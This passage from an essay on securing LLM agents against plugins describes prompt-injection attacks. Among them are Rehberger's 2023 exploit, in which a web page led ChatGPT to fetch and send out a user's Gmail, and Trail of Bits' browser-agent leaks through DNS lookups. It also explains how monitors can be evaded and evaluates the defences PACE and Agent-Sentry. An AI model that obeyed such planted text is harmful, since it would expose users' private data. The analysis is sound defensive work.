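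**Monitoring** could in principle help with all three, but it depends on what the monitor observes. The marketplace in Orca's research scanned skills when they first appeared and again when they reached certain levels of popularity, which left long periods when a skill could change without being scanned. Scanning more often, and scanning linked pages too, would shorten these periods. But a cloaked page can serve harmless content to the scanner. Pillar's server would also have passed if each scan had connected as a new client and made only one or two calls.

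Monitoring what real agents receive and do is therefore better. A text formatter that leads an agent to read login keys should stand out. The agent's own records may not be enough, since under Plugin4Shell they would have listed the approved version. AIR's skill would have been harder to spot, because many legitimate services ask for an e-mail address. Monitoring may also detect the theft of a key too late to prevent it.

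The first three remedies together would have stopped all three cases if the user refused the changed tool or the client used only stored descriptions. None of them would stop a sleeper, such as a remote coupon server that starts selling the basket data it receives. A monitor on the shopper's side wouldn't detect this either, because the client would be sending the server what it had always sent.

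## Whether an authority cap contains the harm, and what it costs

A coupon server that secretly sells its users' data can sell only what the client has sent it. An authority cap therefore limits how much data the server can steal, even if reviewers, signatures and monitors all fail to detect the theft. But a plugin with few permissions can still return text to the model, and that text may lead the agent to use another plugin's permissions.

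### A web page that got hold of a user's mail

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with two ChatGPT plugins. WebPilot opened web pages, and Zapier could read the user's Gmail because the user had connected the account. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog, sets out the attack:

1. The user had ChatGPT open a web page through WebPilot.
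2. Text on the page instructed ChatGPT to find the latest email and summarise it in 20 words.
3. ChatGPT fetched the email through Zapier.
4. ChatGPT added the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address through WebPilot, which delivered the summary to the attacker.

Willison (2023) called it the first working attack he had seen that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins. Neither plugin exceeded its permissions, so a separate cap on each plugin would have allowed every call. The plugins didn't have to be hostile either. WebPilot returned what was on the page, so anyone able to add text to that page could have carried out the attack.

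Zapier added a confirmation step that required the user to authenticate. A plain link in the chat would not have been enough, because the attacker could have instructed ChatGPT to click it. This protected only Zapier. According to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, 51 of 445 approved plugins used OAuth, a standard way to let a program act in a user's account, and Rehberger found the same weakness in several others. One of them, Chat with Code, let a web page make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public. OpenAI removed that plugin, but Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* describes the weakness as systemic.

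The intersection rule would have stopped the theft of the email if the client had counted the page among the sources of the call to Zapier, because the page's origin had not been granted permission to read mail.

### Agentic browsers without a boundary between sites

The same kind of attack still worked on browsers with built-in agents in January 2026. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes tests of several such browsers. It does not name them because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. The agents reused the cookies that keep a user logged in, so they could read any site where the user had an account.

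In one test, a text file on GitHub contained instructions for the agent to open another service, find the user's name in its greeting and put the name in front of "wikipedia.org". The agent tried to open that address. The page doesn't exist, but the browser still has to look up the address, and anyone who can observe unencrypted lookups can read the name. A list of approved destinations did not prevent the leak because Wikipedia was on it. The testers also leaked data through Google searches by combining it with rare search terms whose use an attacker can monitor.

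The agents effectively removed the browser's usual separation between sites, because they could read several sites and then send requests. Information could also move in the other direction, as when a hostile page got an agent to open a login link for an account the attacker controlled. A user who didn't notice might have entered private details there.

As a quick remedy, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. This would keep the agent out of the user's accounts, but the shopping agent could no longer see the basket unless the user logged in again. Newer systems try to keep the logins and track each source's influence from one call to the next.

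### PACE

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these checks have to happen just before each call. Its example is a skill whose code always emails whatever text the model has written. One version's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template and another's tell it to copy in a password, but the code is the same in both. The paper proves that a reviewer whose evidence looks the same for both versions can't safely remove the check on sending for either.

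PACE is a program that runs between an agent and its tools. It keeps a permanent record of each proposed call, its inputs and its outcome, and builds a graph that connects each value to its source. When the agent proposes a call, PACE compares the inputs with values it has already recorded. It can recognise a secret that the agent has converted to Base64, for instance, but not one that the agent has paraphrased or translated.

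PACE also turns the user's request into a set of permissions, with limits on the purpose, resources, inputs, budget and duration. Text from a plugin or from the model can't add to them. Before a call, PACE then makes two checks:

- **The path check** looks for a route through the graph from untrusted text or protected data to an unsafe effect, such as an outgoing message. If it finds one, it looks for the cheapest way to cut the route, which usually means blocking the call.
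- **The effect check** tests nine conditions, including whether the user's request covers the action, whether the action fits the budget and whether it would expose confidential data.

In terms of the intersection rule, the path check does roughly the work of the origins' grants, and the effect check does the work of the task's needs. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, a call that fails the path check can still go ahead if it passes the effect check. They ran it on eight benchmarks with three models. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna include these, each for the kind of attack that succeeded most often:

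| Benchmark | Attack success without PACE | Attack success with PACE | Task score without PACE | Task score with PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) | 100% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| AgentDyn (more open-ended tasks) | 19.5% | 0% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| WASP (web browsing) | 4.8% | 0% | 86.9% | 95.2% |
| MCPTox (hostile MCP tool descriptions) | 86.9% | 2.7% | – | – |
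| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 50.5% | 30.8% | – | – |

MCPTox most closely resembles the danger from an unfamiliar plugin, and PACE stopped nearly all of its attacks. PACE did much worse on InjecAgent with this model, though at most about 3% of InjecAgent attacks succeeded with the other two models. On the full benchmarks, task scores never fell by more than three points.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker that could revise its text after each failure. It attempted 30 goals that the user's request didn't permit, and reached 21 without PACE and none with it. Because there were only 30 goals, the true success rate with PACE could still be as high as 11%.

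### Agent-Sentry

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, a paper from March, take a different approach, which is to learn what an agent's honest work usually looks like. For every input to a call, the agent reports whether the value came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted one, and whether it copied, derived or invented the value. Agent-Sentry then decides in up to three steps:

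1. A classifier estimates how likely the call is to be an attack, from 17 features such as the order of the calls and the sources of the inputs. It allows the call below 33% and blocks it from 66%.
2. For calls in between, a fixed program looks up sensitive inputs, such as account numbers, in a list of values from earlier honest runs. It allows the call if the values are familiar or come from a verified trusted source.
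3. A language model compares any remaining call with the user's request and allows or blocks it.

Where a value comes from matters because the same value can be legitimate in one task and malicious in another. In one of the test environments, users sometimes ask the agent to email a colleague named Lily, and in other tasks an attacker plants instructions to email the same address. A list of approved addresses would either let the attack through or block the legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry can detect that, in the attack, the address came from a tool's output and the user never asked for an email.

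Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry by replaying 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, all of them either successful attacks or honest runs that had finished their tasks. It blocked 96.8% of the attacks and let 96.4% of the honest runs through. For the shopping agent, it blocked 90.3% of attacks, the lowest share of the seven, and let through 93.7% of honest runs. Honest shopping looks more like an attack because it often depends on product details from untrusted pages, and using a coupon code would have the same problem.

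The paper also reports that a version with fixed rules blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of honest runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. But the researchers had fitted those rules to the same runs. On runs held back from fitting, the rules allowed 87.1% of the honest ones. The classifier did worse on unfamiliar work. After training only on the researchers' own dataset, it allowed 64.4% of the honest AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs and fewer than half of the honest shopping runs.

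These figures are hard to compare with PACE's because, in a replay, an agent can't look for another way to finish after a block, and an attacker can't change tactics. Agent-Sentry also relies on the model to identify its own sources. It checks some of these attributions against the original text, but a misled model may still produce false ones. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, found few reports of protection against tampering.

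### How quickly the permissions run out

The usefulness of a cap falls as the agent reads more. Suppose the shopping agent looks at the shop, then a coupon partner, then the unknown site, which has only the default grant to suggest a code:

| What the agent has read so far | What it may do without asking |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Everything the task needs |
| The shop's page | Read the basket, apply a code, pay |
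| The coupon partner's page as well | Read the basket, apply a code |
| The unknown site as well | Nothing |

The unknown site may be honest and have the best code. If the agent wants to try five codes and then pay, it has to ask the user six times. Closing the page doesn't help, because the text stays in the agent's history after the tool is gone.

Trail of Bits proposes an even stricter rule. An agent that has read content from one origin may send requests only to that origin, and an agent that has read content from two may send no requests at all, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model. The shopping agent could no longer apply a code once it had read both the shop's site and the coupon partner's. The rule would reliably prevent one site's data from leaking to another, but it would also prevent most of the work people want such agents to do.

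*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this gradual loss "label creep". PACE's path check shows how serious the loss can be. Li and colleagues tested each check separately on 1,167 cases with the model Qwen 3.8 27B. With the path check alone, task completion fell from 76.8% to 13.6% on AgentDojo and from 66.7% to zero on AgentDyn. On AgentDyn, the check proposed to cut a route in 88% of the recorded calls.

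The effect check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack in this sample and left completion at 64.6%, so most of the protection came from comparing actions with the user's request rather than from tracking influence. On AgentDyn, however, completion fell to 36.7% with the effect check alone and to 33.3% with the complete system. The small losses on the full benchmarks may therefore hide large losses on some kinds of task.

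More precise tracking helps somewhat. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influence each call and drops the labels of the rest. In a test with a small model, this removed half of the label creep but missed real influence in 3.9% of runs. A developer can also give the sensitive tools to a separate agent, so the agent reading coupon pages never holds permission to pay. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* finds that such separation reduces the loss of usefulness but can't fully prevent it.

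### Whether people can judge the requests

A system can ask the user whenever a permission is missing. Li and colleagues don't count this as cutting a path, because a confirmation informs the user without changing what the call can do. Its value depends entirely on the user's judgement.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. More worrying, testers in an Anthropic test stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 89%, according to Hyrax, a site for developers. People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise people's failures, because it published the comparison to justify making automatic review the default,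 but one would expect tired users to catch fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

Better prompts can improve these decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the individual rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

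When the prompt gave only a short description of the next action, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When it also gave the exact inputs, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. A third design presented the same facts as a consequence, for example that the attachment contained data from the raw rows, and they approved 24.2%. The last improvement could be chance, because each design had only 20 volunteers. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer, and volunteers rejected slightly more legitimate requests.

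Even with the best design in the study, almost a quarter of the unsafe requests got through. The volunteers had reason to be alert because half of what they saw was unsafe, whereas shoppers would encounter an attack far less often.

Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring program with no people involved. The program blocked whatever it classified as forbidden or couldn't assess. This reduced unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 hostile runs with one model. Completed honest tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. The researchers suggest leaving clear cases to the program and asking people about the uncertain ones, while telling them what evidence is missing. This seems a better use of people's attention than asking them to approve everything.

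### Fewer questions through narrow channels and endorsement

A client can also avoid questions by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's steps. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) store such text in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have an isolated second model answer a limited question about it. Similarly, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) limits a checking model's reply to "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation might reveal protected data.

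Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that four agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

| How the agent decides when to ask | Total approvals | Tasks finished with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Only when the sources of a call break a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| The same, with untrusted text hidden in variables | 18.8 | 50.1% |
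| The same, with a planning model that knows the rules | About 17 | 59.1% |

Tracking sources can therefore lead to fewer interruptions than asking about everything. An agent that never asks would interrupt even less, but it would have paid as soon as the coupon site prompted it to.

Hiding text from the model works best when the agent doesn't need to understand the text. On WASP, where the tasks were to comment or vote on posts, the agent needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The method works well for a coupon code, which the agent only has to copy into a field. It is harder to apply when a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email, because the model has to read the email to plan the work.

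For such cases, the agent can ask the user to endorse the text, after which the client treats it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. But a user who overlooks one hostile line has approved whatever it leads to. In the coupon search, endorsing the whole page would restore the agent's permission to pay, but the note about paying immediately could then influence the agent too. Endorsing only the coupon code would be safer.

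Kolluri and colleagues don't allow a similar blanket approval for releasing private data. Whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation, so their agent asks about each call. They also assume that tools and their descriptions are honest, which a client can't assume about a plugin it has just found. For common kinds of plugin, the client could write its own description, such as "returns a coupon code", and show the model that instead of the publisher's.

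### Harm within the granted permissions

Some harm requires only the ability to return text. Trail of Bits got an agent to tell its user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon and to recommend a company that didn't exist. A coupon tool could falsely report that no valid code exists, or direct the customer to a shop that pays it a commission. Agent-Sentry isn't designed to stop attacks that change only the agent's answer.

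Other attacks use only the permissions granted to one site. In another Trail of Bits test, a direct message on Instagram led the agent to collect the names of the user's contacts, which it could send to the attacker through Instagram's chat. A cap by origin would allow both steps if the user had let the agent read and write messages there. Similarly, a hostile product review on the shop's page would carry the shop's permission to take payment. The client can reduce this danger by treating text from other users as a separate, untrusted source, as Kolluri and colleagues did on WASP.

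A user's request can also leave too much unspecified. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, a convincing fake invoice can supply the attacker's account number. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their system wouldn't reliably catch this attack. PACE has a similar gap, because the permissions it derives from the request may allow what the attacker wants to do.

A cap also can't correct an approval that was too broad. Users who connected Zapier in 2023 could give ChatGPT access to mail, files and workplace chat through a single plugin, and a cap based on that approval would have allowed all of it. Narrower grants take more work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which are safe but need new settings for every new capability.

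For the boots purchase, the client could limit the shop's grant to this basket, the displayed total and a single order. The worst a hostile review could then cause through the permission to pay would be a purchase of the boots at full price.
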